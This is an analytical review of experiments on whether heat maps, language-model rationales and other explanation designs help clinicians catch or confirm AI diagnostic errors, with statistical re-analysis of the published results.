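A senior radiologist drew these heat maps by hand to mark the areas most likely to look abnormal. They arguably made more medical sense than an algorithm's maps would have, although they didn't show how any system reached its diagnoses. Participants had to click a button to see them, and the evidence-card experiment by Han and colleagues suggests that many people don't click when they are about to accept a mistake. The weak effect may therefore partly reflect how often radiologists opened the maps.

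Explanations may also make people accept output sooner. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes a 2024 experiment in which physicians read chest X-rays with AI advice. Some saw local explanations, which concern the particular image rather than how the system works in general. Both radiologists and other physicians tended to trust the AI's diagnosis more quickly with a local explanation, whether or not the diagnosis was right. This saves time when the diagnosis is right, but it leaves a physician who has made the same mistake as the system less time to notice it.

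### The overall count

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed research published up to May 2025 in which at least 30 health professionals used AI advice. Thirteen of the studies measured whether explanations changed clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline.

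Seven of the 13 studies reported a statistically significant effect, whereas only about one in 20 would be expected to find one by chance if explanations never made any difference. Journals may be more willing to publish striking results, which would inflate that number, but the count still suggests that explanations have real effects, which depend on the explanation, the clinician and the case. A study can also find "no effect" because a gain on correct output cancelled out a loss on wrong output, as could have happened in Senoner and colleagues' experiment if their system had been wrong more often.

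The review has some evidence of this pattern. In two studies, explanations improved clinicians' performance by making them accept correct advice more often. In three, explanations made them more likely to accept wrong advice. But in other studies, clinicians trusted the AI less after seeing its explanation for a wrong answer, which is what explanations meant to help clinicians correct errors should do.

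The findings on expertise are also mixed. In one study in the review, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was uncertain. This is roughly the reverse of the 2023 X-ray result. In another study, the experts who found explanations useful performed worse with them.

Jackson and colleagues counted studies without weighting them by size or quality. Only two of the 45 studies in their review took place in real clinical settings, and in 12 the researchers made up the AI's advice. The review also leaves out the newest experiments and those with few readers, such as the ones in Milan and on fetal age. Adding the newest results would not settle much because they conflict. The brain-scan study and the second melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues favour explanations, but the fetal-age study found no clear effect on accuracy, and physicians in the dermatology experiment did best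 without explanations.

### Which experiments can isolate confirmation

Researchers studying confirmation have to record each clinician's own diagnosis before showing her the system's output. They also have to vary the explanation while keeping the output the same, and include cases in which the system is wrong. The table compares the main experiments on these points.

| Experiment | Clinician's own diagnosis first? | Comparison with and without explanation | Includes wrong output? |
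|---|---|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues | No | Random groups | Yes |
| *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* | No | Same physicians | No |
| Gaube and colleagues | In a separate session | Same clinicians, order varied | Yes |
| Jin and colleagues | Yes | Same surgeons, explanation last | Yes |
| Carmichael and colleagues | No | Same optometrists, different patients | Yes |
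| Mammography in Milan (AuntMinnieEurope) | For half of the altered cases | Same radiologists, explanation last | Yes |
| Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues | Only if the radiologist chose to wait | Random groups | Yes |

Senoner and colleagues found that radiologists with heat maps followed correct output nearly 10 percentage points more often. Some of them may have used the heat map to confirm a diagnosis, having already cleared an X-ray and then felt less tempted to change their minds when the system agreed. Others may have suspected a lesion and corrected their diagnosis because the heat map persuaded them that the system was right. The published percentages don't separate these two groups.

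A researcher could roughly separate the two using data from the brain-scan study, because every participant also diagnosed every scan without AI. The researcher could take the scans that both a clinician alone and the system got right, then check how often the clinician still got them right with the prediction and with the marks. Clinicians would get some of these scans wrong by chance, as may have happened in the eardrum study, but about equally often in both AI sessions, so the difference between the sessions would show the effect of the marks.

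Some designs can't isolate the effect of an explanation. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, a 2026 study, three radiologists read 912 CT images without heat maps and then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. But they had already seen every image once by the second reading, so practice may explain both gains.

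The best design would have each clinician first commit to a diagnosis, as in Jin and colleagues' study, and then randomly assign her to see the system's output alone or with an explanation, as in Senoner and colleagues' study. In cases where the clinician and the system agreed, researchers could compare how many correct diagnoses each group kept and how many wrong ones it reopened. Because both groups would get a second look at the image, any difference between them would come from the explanation.

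Such an experiment would need many cases because shared errors are rare. Suppose clinicians who see no explanation reopen 15% of their shared errors, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%. By the usual formula, the researchers need about 120 shared errors in each group. If 7% of diagnoses are shared errors, as for the invented doctor, each group needs about 1,700 diagnoses, and more once the researchers allow for each clinician making many of them.

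Senoner and colleagues collected 5,650 assessments, or roughly 2,800 per group. An experiment of about that size could have measured confirmation directly if the radiologists had given their own diagnoses before seeing the score.

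## Experiments with written explanations from language models

Unlike a heat map, a written rationale gives reasons that a doctor can check against the X-ray and the chart. But a language model that can justify a diagnosis of pneumonia by citing an opacity, a fever and a high CRP can argue just as fluently for heart failure by citing the size of the heart.

### Where the reasons come from

In the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, an image classifier made each diagnosis. The researchers then sent the image and the diagnosis, right or wrong, to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images. They told it to list reasons for the diagnosis and nothing else, so it had no room to disagree. Its reasons can't have influenced the diagnosis, because the classifier had already made it.

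In *Fool Me Once?*, the network that made the diagnosis also wrote the explanation. It predicted a finding from the X-ray, then generated text from the image and the prediction. The researchers had trained it on sentences from radiology reports, which describe where a finding is, how large it is and how sure the radiologist was. It therefore learned how radiologists justify a diagnosis of pneumonia, which may have little to do with how the network reached its own diagnosis.

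In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-4 to reason step by step towards a diagnosis. The reasoning can affect the diagnosis, because a language model generates each word from the words before it. But the model may also be inclined towards one diagnosis from the start and generate steps that lead to it. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have found such explanations unfaithful.

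If the marker on the portable X-ray had led a system to diagnose pneumonia, these three methods probably wouldn't produce a sentence about the marker, because radiologists don't cite markers as evidence of pneumonia.

### Correct advice with a poor explanation

*Fool Me Once?* tested what happens when a correct AI suggestion comes with a poor explanation, and when an incorrect one comes with a good explanation. Its 85 participants were medical students and doctors who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each of 80 X-rays, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant decided whether it was present. Each participant saw 20 suggestions without an explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with text and 20 with both. The suggestions were right 70% of the time.

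Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was factually correct, and the researchers split the explanations into a more accurate and a less accurate half. They named each of the four combinations after the effect they expected it to have.

| | AI's suggestion is right | AI's suggestion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Better explanation** | Convincing | Misleading |
| **Worse explanation** | Confusing | Revealing |

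In one of the confusing cases, the AI correctly suggested aspiration (food or fluid in the lungs), but its explanations were poor, and participants did worse than with no explanation. When a correct suggestion came with a poor explanation, participants were 6.6 percentage points more accurate with text than with a heat map, and 5.7 points more accurate than with both together. They seem to have been more willing to overlook mistakes in a written explanation.

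Overlooking mistakes in an explanation helps a clinician who has the right diagnosis. If a doctor has correctly diagnosed pneumonia and the explanation puts it in the wrong lobe, she is better off keeping her diagnosis. But when the AI's suggestion is wrong, mistakes in the explanation may be her only clue. When the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text than with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with the two combined. In the misleading cases, they were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI when they saw text than when they saw no explanation.

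A poor explanation should make a clinician somewhat less confident in the diagnosis, since the explanations of wrong suggestions contained much less correct information. If 18 of the 24 wrong suggestions among the 80 X-rays had explanations in the worse half, suggestions with worse explanations would be right 22 times out of 40 (55%), and those with better explanations 34 times out of 40 (85%). A doctor who saw a worse explanation would then have good reason to look at the X-ray again, but not to drop the diagnosis, because it would still be right more often than not.

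Text and heat maps worked best together. In the convincing and revealing cases, participants who saw both were 7.1 points more accurate than those who saw only text. Perhaps the heat map helped them check whether the text described the right part of the lung.

Participants didn't notice that text alone was misleading them. They ranked it above the other displays on average, and estimated that the system with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. Text didn't significantly change how often they called a finding "definitely" rather than "maybe" present.

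Across all 80 X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays, because the gains and losses cancelled out. The researchers made many comparisons, and several of the differences only just reached statistical significance. Participants gave no diagnosis before seeing the suggestion, so the study couldn't measure how many of them were confirming a view they already held.

### Does text help people tell right from wrong?

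If an explanation helps people judge a system's output, it should make them accept correct output more often without doing the same for incorrect output. Average accuracy is a poor guide to this. Suppose the system is right in a share $p$ of cases, and the explanation raises acceptance by $\Delta_R$ when it is right and by $\Delta_W$ when it is wrong. For a yes-or-no question, accuracy changes by

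$$p\,\Delta_R-(1-p)\,\Delta_W.$$

If a system is right 80% of the time, an explanation that makes clinicians five percentage points more likely to accept its diagnosis, whether the diagnosis is correct or not, raises their accuracy by three points. This happens even though they are no better at telling correct diagnoses from incorrect ones.

In a study by Xu and colleagues, lay people tried to tell melanomas from moles in 12 photographs, with help from a system that classified 10 of them correctly. Compared with people's own first judgements, the prediction alone raised accuracy by 8.6 points when it was right and lowered it by 14.6 points when it was wrong. With an explanation written by GPT-4V, the gain was 13.4 points and the loss 21.1. The explanation therefore increased acceptance of the system's answer by 4.8 points when it was right and 6.5 points when it was wrong.

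Lay people still gained the most overall from text (7.7 points, compared with 4.8 from the prediction alone) because the system was usually right. By the formula above, they would have done better without the text if the system had been right less than about 58% of the time.

Lay people readily accepted poor written explanations. When the system was right but three dermatologists had rated its explanation as poor, text improved lay people's accuracy by 11.7 points more than heat maps did.

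Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented features. More often, it cited features that were only partly present or hard to see. For example, when the classifier mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma, the written explanation cited the mole's asymmetry. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but harmless moles can be asymmetrical too.

Lay people's confidence rose by only 1.5% on average with the system's help. When the system was wrong, however, written explanations made people's confidence match their accuracy less closely. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that people were more confident in their wrong answers when a language model had explained them.

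*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports a similar result in a non-medical task. Its 240 participants, none of them professional car dealers, judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was correct for 75% of the cars. When the advice came with a written explanation, participants followed correct advice 4.7 percentage points more often and incorrect advice 2.3 points more often, a difference that could be due to chance.

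Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. This made them follow the overall advice more often, but only when the two verdicts agreed. They treated agreement as evidence that the advice was right, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

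Spitzer and colleagues' main result was more encouraging. They gave 101 US radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years' medical experience, 20 cases each from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a series of diagnostic puzzles. Each case had a short description and a CT or MRI scan, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis.

The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group had no AI. The other three each saw a different type of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list.

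Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists to identify and correct the model's errors. The comparison with the plain diagnosis doesn't support this. GPT-4 was itself more accurate when it reasoned step by step, with 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. From the published percentages and group sizes, one can work out how often radiologists followed it:

| | Plain diagnosis | Step-by-step reasoning |
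|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 right | 89% | 92% |
| GPT-4 wrong | 28% | 30% |

The radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses about equally often in both groups. By following correct diagnoses, they got 66.7% of cases right (75% × 88.9%) with the plain diagnosis and 73.9% (80% × 92.4%) with the reasoning. This 7.2-point difference accounts for the whole advantage. About 4.5 points came from the extra case that GPT-4 got right, and about 2.7 from radiologists accepting correct diagnoses more often.

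The evidence is mixed on whether the reasoning helped radiologists beyond making GPT-4 more accurate. When the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists who saw the reasoning still had about 1.7 times the odds of a correct diagnosis. But in cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally correct in every format, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with the reasoning and 89.6% with the plain diagnosis, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 made only four or five errors in each of these two formats, too few for a firm conclusion about how radiologists handle errors.

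Radiologists followed a correct diagnosis 94.0% of the time when its explanation was incorrect and 90.8% of the time when the explanation was correct. Like the students and doctors in *Fool Me Once?*, they mostly kept a correct diagnosis despite a faulty explanation. They may not have noticed the faults, or they may have had their own reasons to be sure of the diagnosis. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities because no initial diagnoses were recorded.

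The list of five diagnoses had the worst effect on radiologists' ability to catch errors. When the top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave it as their answer 80.0% of the time if its explanation was also incorrect and 63.3% of the time if its explanation was correct. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of diagnoses that aren't on it.

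### When a better rationale makes a wrong diagnosis more persuasive

Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital directly examined the quality of the rationale in a study published in *Radiology* in August 2026. Ten readers evaluated 100 chest imaging cases with suggestions from language models, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*.

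The researchers set up the assistance in two ways. GPT-5 received clinical details and a radiologist's written description of the images, and was right in 76% of cases. GPT-4o, an older model, received the clinical details and the images themselves, and was right in 27%.

Readers accepted more suggestions when the rationale was better, and the increase was larger for incorrect suggestions than for correct ones. The odds of rejecting a correct suggestion fell by 21%, while the odds of accepting an incorrect one rose by 71%. A reader who would otherwise accept 80% of correct suggestions and 40% of incorrect ones would accept about 84% and 53% with better rationales.

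The researchers illustrate this with two patients. One was a 61-year-old man with diabetes who had mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection. The model suggested the right diagnosis, and its rationale connected a ring-shaped sign on the CT scan with fast-growing cavities. The rationale scored 5 out of 5. Three of five readers had started with a wrong diagnosis, and all five ended with the right one.

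The other patient was a 50-year-old woman with a lump in her chest wall. She had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, but the model suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer. The model's rationale scored 4 out of 5 and described a well-defined nodule that spanned the pleura and the space between the ribs. Four of five readers accepted the suggestion. The description may well have been accurate, but it didn't rule out the right diagnosis.

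Song and colleagues did not assign good and bad rationales at random, so the quality of the writing may not be what persuaded readers. A model can probably write a better rationale for a wrong diagnosis when the scan resembles that disease, and readers would be more likely to make the same mistake on such a scan without help. Most of the wrong suggestions also came from GPT-4o, which was wrong about 73 of the 100 cases, while GPT-5 was wrong about 24.

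The model's confidence was a more useful signal. The odds that reader and model would work together successfully were 3.8 times as high when the model's confidence was high, although this effect was weaker among expert readers.

### Why expertise protects some readers

In Xu and colleagues' study, written explanations swayed lay people but apparently not physicians. In a separate experiment, the physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for photographs of skin conditions, with help from a system that was right about 79% of the time. When the system was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever kind of explanation they saw.

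The lead author, Xuhai Xu, told Zewe that clinicians start from their own diagnosis and compare the system's output with what they have learned, which lets them catch bad explanations. A lay person may use the same explanation to form an initial opinion. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, he adds that the explanation may become part of the evidence that convinces less experienced users. On this account, physicians used explanations to confirm a diagnosis they had already made, which lay people could not do without a diagnosis of their own.

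That is plausible, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Without the system, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so there were few correct diagnoses that the system could have led them to abandon. Accuracy also can't show whether they adopted the system's wrong diagnoses. If a physician mistakes the rash of Lyme disease for ringworm, then switches to the system's wrong diagnosis of eczema, the system has misled her, but her accuracy is zero before and after.

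Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students, who are a fairer comparison with the physicians than lay people are. The students relied on the system more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers also labelled participants "deferential" if they were never right when the system was wrong, and found more of them among the students. But this label is unreliable in such a hard task. A physician who ignored the system and was right 11.5% of the time would still have a 78% chance of getting two such images both wrong and being labelled deferential.

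The physicians' independence also kept their first-choice accuracy far below the system's. With the system's help, their first choice was right about 33% of the time. The right diagnosis was among their three choices about 60% of the time, so they often listed it without putting it first. Their first-choice accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with text, though the difference between these gains may be due to chance.

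Text explanations may have helped the physicians judge how confident to be. Their confidence rose significantly with text (by 3.5%) and with heat maps (by 2.8%), but not with the prediction alone. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with text, compared with 0.08 without the system. When the system was wrong, the other displays weakened this correlation, but text did not.

This would help clinicians confirm correct diagnoses, because a clinician who has kept her diagnosis still has to decide whether to order another test. But the significance level reported for the 0.49 implies only about 26 data points, so it can't be a comparison of individual diagnoses. It may only mean that the more confident physicians were also more accurate, which would not show that each physician was surer of her right diagnoses than of her wrong ones.

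Expertise also partly protected readers in Song and colleagues' study. Greater expertise cut the odds of accepting an incorrect suggestion by 46%, and greater confidence in one's own judgement cut them by 20%. If the effects of expertise and rationale quality multiply, their combined odds ratio is about 0.92 (0.54 × 1.71). An expert who reads a persuasive rationale for a wrong diagnosis would then be almost as likely to accept it as a less expert reader who sees a weaker rationale.

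The protection may also depend on physicians reaching their own diagnosis first. The share of physicians whom Xu and colleagues labelled deferential was 19 percentage points higher among those who saw the system's answer and a written explanation before giving a diagnosis than among those who gave one first. The label has the same weakness here, and physicians' final accuracy was about the same in either order. Still, a physician who reads a fluent rationale before looking properly at the image has no diagnosis of her own to check it against, which puts her in much the same position as a lay person.

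Even a physician who decides first is unlikely to catch an error she shares with the system, such as mistaking an old scar for pneumonia. The more accurate set-up in Song and colleagues' study would make this problem worse if a hospital used it with the physician's own description of the X-ray. If she wrote "new consolidation", GPT-5 would infer pneumonia from those words and could not recognise the scar, because it would not receive the image.

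## Ways of showing explanations that make confirmation informative

An explanation can help a doctor confirm a diagnosis only if it tends to look different when the diagnosis is wrong, and only if she can see the difference. Odds make this precise. If she and the system agree on a diagnosis and she then examines the explanation,

$$\text{new odds that it is right}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{what she sees}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{what she sees}\mid\text{wrong})}.$$

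If a heat map is as likely to mark a shadow in red when it is an old scar as when it is an infection, the ratio of these two probabilities is 1, and the heat map should not change a clinician's confidence. The ratio also depends on what she can check. If a rationale for a wrong diagnosis cites a faint opacity that isn't there, the mistake helps her only if she can tell that the opacity is absent.

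Designers can erase the difference by making explanations more plausible. Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, wrote explanations for a model that diagnoses why patients briefly lost consciousness. The simplest kind cited the two findings that had influenced the model most. If either was missing from medical experts' list of findings relevant to that diagnosis, the researchers replaced it with a less influential finding from the list. In the pneumonia case, the same policy would cite the fever instead of the marker from the portable X-ray machine. The doctor would then see sensible reasons whether or not the diagnosis was mainly based on them.

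### Explanations a clinician can verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets someone verify the answer. In its clearest example, a system reports that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the answer or solve the maze herself. If the system also draws the route, she can check it in seconds by tracing it, however the system found it. She and the system can then do better together than either would alone, even if the system is less accurate than she is.

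Fok and Weld tabulated 29 comparisons from earlier studies and judged that the explanation allowed verification in five. In all five, the people and the AI together outperformed both the people alone and the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and its confidence were enough to achieve this without an explanation. However, the results were already known when Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification. The only medical comparison, from the sepsis-treatment study in which clinicians thought aloud, was one of the 21 in which the people and the AI together did not outperform both.

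Fok and Weld themselves raise the main objection, which is that most decisions people want help with, including medical ones, can't be easily verified. Sepsis is an extreme example. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, point out that the standard test, a blood culture, takes at least eight hours, which is probably too late for the patient.

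But verification can be partial. Fok and Weld think that drawing 90% of the route through the maze might still help, because it leaves the person little to search. The doctor can verify that the shadow on the X-ray is new, which would rule out an old scar, even though she can't verify at the bedside that bacteria are causing it.

Some checks can support an answer but can't refute it. If the drawn route runs through a wall, the explanation is bad, but another route may exist. Likewise, if a rationale cites a nonexistent opacity, the man may still have pneumonia.

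Fok and Weld also consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision. That view applies when a doctor is checking a recommendation against the patient, but not when she is asking what the system's agreement adds to her own diagnosis.

### Matching the patient against labelled images

In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) tried to make diagnoses verifiable by giving physicians images to compare with the patient's X-ray. When the system proposes fluid around the lungs, for example, it also retrieves four X-rays that physicians have labelled with that diagnosis. The physician then decides whether the patient's X-ray shows the same thing. The two factors are the system's retrieval of correct images and the physician's recognition of the disease in them.

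The researchers tested this on 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays, three with each of four displays, choosing from 14 options. The system's diagnosis was correct for two-thirds of the X-rays. The table shows how often the physicians were right.

| | No AI | Diagnosis alone | Diagnosis and optional heat map | Diagnosis and labelled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
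| System right | 45% | 64% | 65% | 69% |
| System wrong | 24% | 27% | 25% | 27% |

The labelled images may have helped physicians accept correct diagnoses, but the gain over the diagnosis alone is only about seven readings out of 138, which could easily be chance. When the system was wrong, the images made no difference. Across all the X-rays, accuracy works out at about 55% with the images and 52% with the diagnosis alone. Solomon and colleagues give 70% as the overall accuracy with the images, but that is roughly the accuracy when the system was correct.

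The images seemed to help most when physicians had little confidence in their answers. About 30% of these low-confidence answers were correct with the images, compared with about 15% with the diagnosis alone. However, physicians rated their confidence after seeing the display, so the X-rays that received low-confidence answers may have been harder in one group than in the other.

This design is weak when the physician already agrees with the system. The system retrieves the same kind of pictures whether its diagnosis is right or wrong, so she can catch an error only if they don't match her patient's X-ray, and an old scar that looks like pneumonia will match. Showing four X-rays of old scars beside the four of pneumonia would let her compare the two diagnoses, but she would have twice as many images to study. Solomon and colleagues didn't measure how long physicians took or ask them for a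 diagnosis before showing the output.

### Evidence for the other diagnoses

Fok and Weld describe a second maze, more like diagnosis, in which a person must decide which of three exits is nearest. If the system draws only the route to the exit it recommends, she still has to find the other two routes herself. They predict that drawing the shortest route to each exit would solve this problem. Similarly, a doctor can't judge much from the reasons for diagnosing pneumonia until she has seen how well an old scar, heart failure or a clot would account for the same findings.

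The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed building decision support around this idea, which he calls evaluative AI. As Liedeker and colleagues summarise it, the system gives evidence for and against possible decisions, and the user weighs it. If the doctor proposed pneumonia, the system might show her the fever and high CRP as evidence for it, and the shadow's unusually sharp edges, which suggest a scar, as evidence against it. She could then propose a scar and see the evidence for and against that. Because the display doesn't depend on whether she and the system agree, she would see evidence against her diagnosis even when nothing had prompted her to look for it.

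Evaluative AI would take a clinician more time. Fok and Weld group it with cognitive forcing techniques, which make people think before they accept an answer. These techniques can raise accuracy, but people take longer, work harder and may be less satisfied.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, cite an encouraging result from fact-checking, where seeing reasons both for and against a claim made people rely less on a language model's wrong answers. Their own experiment tested a narrower idea. A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this rather than that?", and their system generates one in four steps:

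1. One model chooses a recommendation.
2. Another model, trained on people's earlier answers, predicts what a person would probably choose instead.
3. The software works out on which points the two options differ.
4. A language model turns those points into a short text.

In a medical version, the explanation might be that pneumonia fits better than heart failure because the man has a fever and a normal-sized heart.

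The 628 participants were lay people who chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional characters. The AI was right about 71% of the time. Participants who had seen contrastive explanations got 47% of later tasks right without AI, compared with 39% for those who had seen ordinary one-sided explanations. But while they had the AI's help, the two groups were about equally accurate (56% and 58%), and both followed 58% of the wrong recommendations.

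The contrast may have failed to expose the AI's errors because of how the researchers constructed them. Whenever the recommendation was wrong, the alternative was even worse, so the comparison never included the right answer. A doctor would have the same problem if the system compared pneumonia with heart failure when the shadow was actually an old scar.

In another version, participants answered first and the system contrasted its recommendation with their answer. If the two matched, the system gave only reasons supporting their choice, so people confirming an answer saw no contrast. When a clinician and a diagnostic system agree, the system would do better to contrast their diagnosis with the condition that clinicians most often mistake for it, or with the one most dangerous to miss.

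Clinicians may not welcome such comparisons. Liedeker and colleagues asked eight physicians to diagnose ten real patients and then rate three kinds of explanation, one of which gave reasons for ruling out the other two possible diagnoses. The physicians found this kind less plausible and harder to understand than a simple list of findings, although they often ruled out alternatives when explaining their own diagnoses. They may not have needed the comparison, since all eight diagnosed eight of the ten patients correctly. The study didn't test whether any explanation would have changed a diagnosis.

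Showing evidence for other diseases can also do harm. At Moorfields, marks that suggested a disease the system had ruled out led optometrists to abandon correct diagnoses. A display of evidence against pneumonia should therefore indicate how strong that evidence is, for example by showing how often patients with pneumonia have the same feature.

### Suggesting the next test

Zhang and colleagues built SepsisLab, a prototype that suggests what evidence to collect next. Before designing it, they interviewed five physicians and a nurse who had used a commercial sepsis alert and come to ignore it. The alert often arrived after the clinicians had started treatment. It listed the factors behind each score, but the list was so deep in the interface that only one of the six knew about it.

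SepsisLab plots the patient's predicted risk over the next four hours, with a grey band showing the uncertainty. Much of this uncertainty comes from laboratory tests not yet done. The software estimates it by filling in the missing results with many plausible values and measuring how widely the predictions spread. It then ranks the tests by the expected reduction in spread, $U-U_i$, where $U$ is the current spread and $U_i$ is the average spread remaining after the result of test $i$. Before deciding whether to order a test, such as lactate, a clinician can click on it to see how much its result should narrow the band.

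Zhang and colleagues tested the recommendations on past hospital records. They measured AUC, the chance that the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. The AUC was 0.79 with no laboratory results, 0.89 with the 9.6% of results that the software selected, and 0.90 with all of them.

A new test can help with confirmation because its result may count against a diagnosis that both the doctor and the system accept. But SepsisLab recommends tests only if the model is uncertain enough about its prediction. It measures this uncertainty as entropy, which for a predicted risk $p$ is

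$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This equals 1 at a risk of 50%, 0.53 at 88% and 0.08 at 99%. If a similar system gave a 99% probability that an old scar was pneumonia, it would probably recommend nothing. It also couldn't recommend anything outside its list of inputs, such as checking last year's X-ray.

The six clinicians later tried the prototype on the records of ten past patients. They liked it, and one physician said he would happily order the laboratory tests it suggested, though another warned against showing too much information at once. The researchers collected opinions and did not measure diagnostic accuracy. The clinicians were also likely to approve of the prototype because the researchers had designed it around their complaints.

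### The system's record on similar patients

A doctor could read a single number faster than any of these displays. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) trained a decision tree to predict where another model makes mistakes. The tree groups similar cases, and the screen shows the model's past accuracy on the current patient's group beside its overall accuracy. The doctor with the pneumonia patient might see that the system is right for 65% of similar portable X-rays and 85% of X-rays overall.

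Behzad and colleagues tested this on 272 lay people, who guessed from census data whether individuals earned more than $80,000. One group had no AI. The other four saw an AI's predictions, either alone or with its overall accuracy (80%), its confidence in each prediction, or its record on similar people. The researchers report that any information about the AI's performance improved participants' decisions. The confidence scores and the record on similar people both helped participants judge when to follow the AI, and the record seemed slightly better.

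*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) presents to physicians what appears to be the same study, with a different emphasis. It reports that stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier account. Giving the AI's record on similar cases did improve them, especially when the AI was wrong but confident.

It isn't obvious why the record would help most in those cases. The AI was wrong about eight of the 40 people in the main task, and Behzad and colleagues chose four of these errors so that the confidence score and the record were both above 80%. The record was therefore misleading too, although a record of 83% might have made participants more cautious than a confidence score of 95%.

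Fok and Weld's argument supports using a case-specific record. If a doctor knows only that the system is usually more accurate than she is, her best policy is to defer to it every time, and she can't outperform it unless she also knows where it is weak.

Narrower groups make the record more relevant but less certain. If the system was right for 17 of 20 similar patients, its true accuracy in that group could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 97%. For confirmation, the record should also include only past cases in which a clinician and the system agreed. Even then, the figure would be the same for every patient in the group, so the doctor could learn from it to look harder at portable X-rays, but not which of her diagnoses from them were wrong.

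### The hybrid confirmation tree

The hybrid confirmation tree relies on independent decisions instead of explanations. A clinician and a system each decide without seeing the other's answer. If the answers match, that answer is the final decision. If they differ, a second clinician decides. This resembles Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement, except that the first clinician never sees the system's output, so she cannot change her mind in response to it.

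Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, derive its accuracy for yes-or-no questions. If each clinician is right with probability $p_H$, the system is right with probability $p_M$, and their errors are independent, the accuracy is

$$p_Hp_M+p_H^2(1-p_M)+p_H(1-p_H)p_M.$$

The first term covers the cases where the first clinician and the system are both right. The other two cover disagreements that the second clinician settles correctly. If each clinician is right 80% of the time and the system 85% of the time, the total is 68% + 9.6% + 13.6%, or 91.2%. A majority vote of three such clinicians would be right 89.6% of the time and would need an average of 2.32 clinicians per patient, compared with 1.29 for the tree.

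A clinician who hasn't seen the system's answer can't defer to it. The two may still make errors on the same hard cases, but probably less often than two clinicians would. In five of the six datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people's decisions correlated more strongly with other people's than with the machine's.

Two of those datasets concerned skin cancer, and the others included deepfake videos and political forecasts. The researchers combined decisions that people and machines had already made rather than running a new trial. The tree was more accurate than a three-person majority vote in every dataset, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and used 28–44% fewer human decisions. However, the machine alone was more accurate than the tree in all six, so the main argument for the tree is that a human approves every decision.

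In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision. They reanalysed about 41,800 decisions from ten datasets. In the four medical datasets, dermatologists judged skin lesions and endoscopists judged growths in the bowel. Overall, the tree was 4.45 points more accurate.

The tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advised people when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. It was more accurate on average because the AI was right 77% of the time. By these figures, the tree would lose its advantage if the AI were right less than about 53% of the time.

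People who saw the AI's advice were reluctant to change their minds. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time, whereas an independent second person gave that answer 71% of the time. When the AI disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, whereas the second person gave that answer only 47% of the time. These were probably hard cases, in which the second person tended to make the same mistake as the AI.

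The tree needed a second person in 22–49% of cases, while the advised person always worked alone, so some of the 4.45 points may come simply from the extra person.

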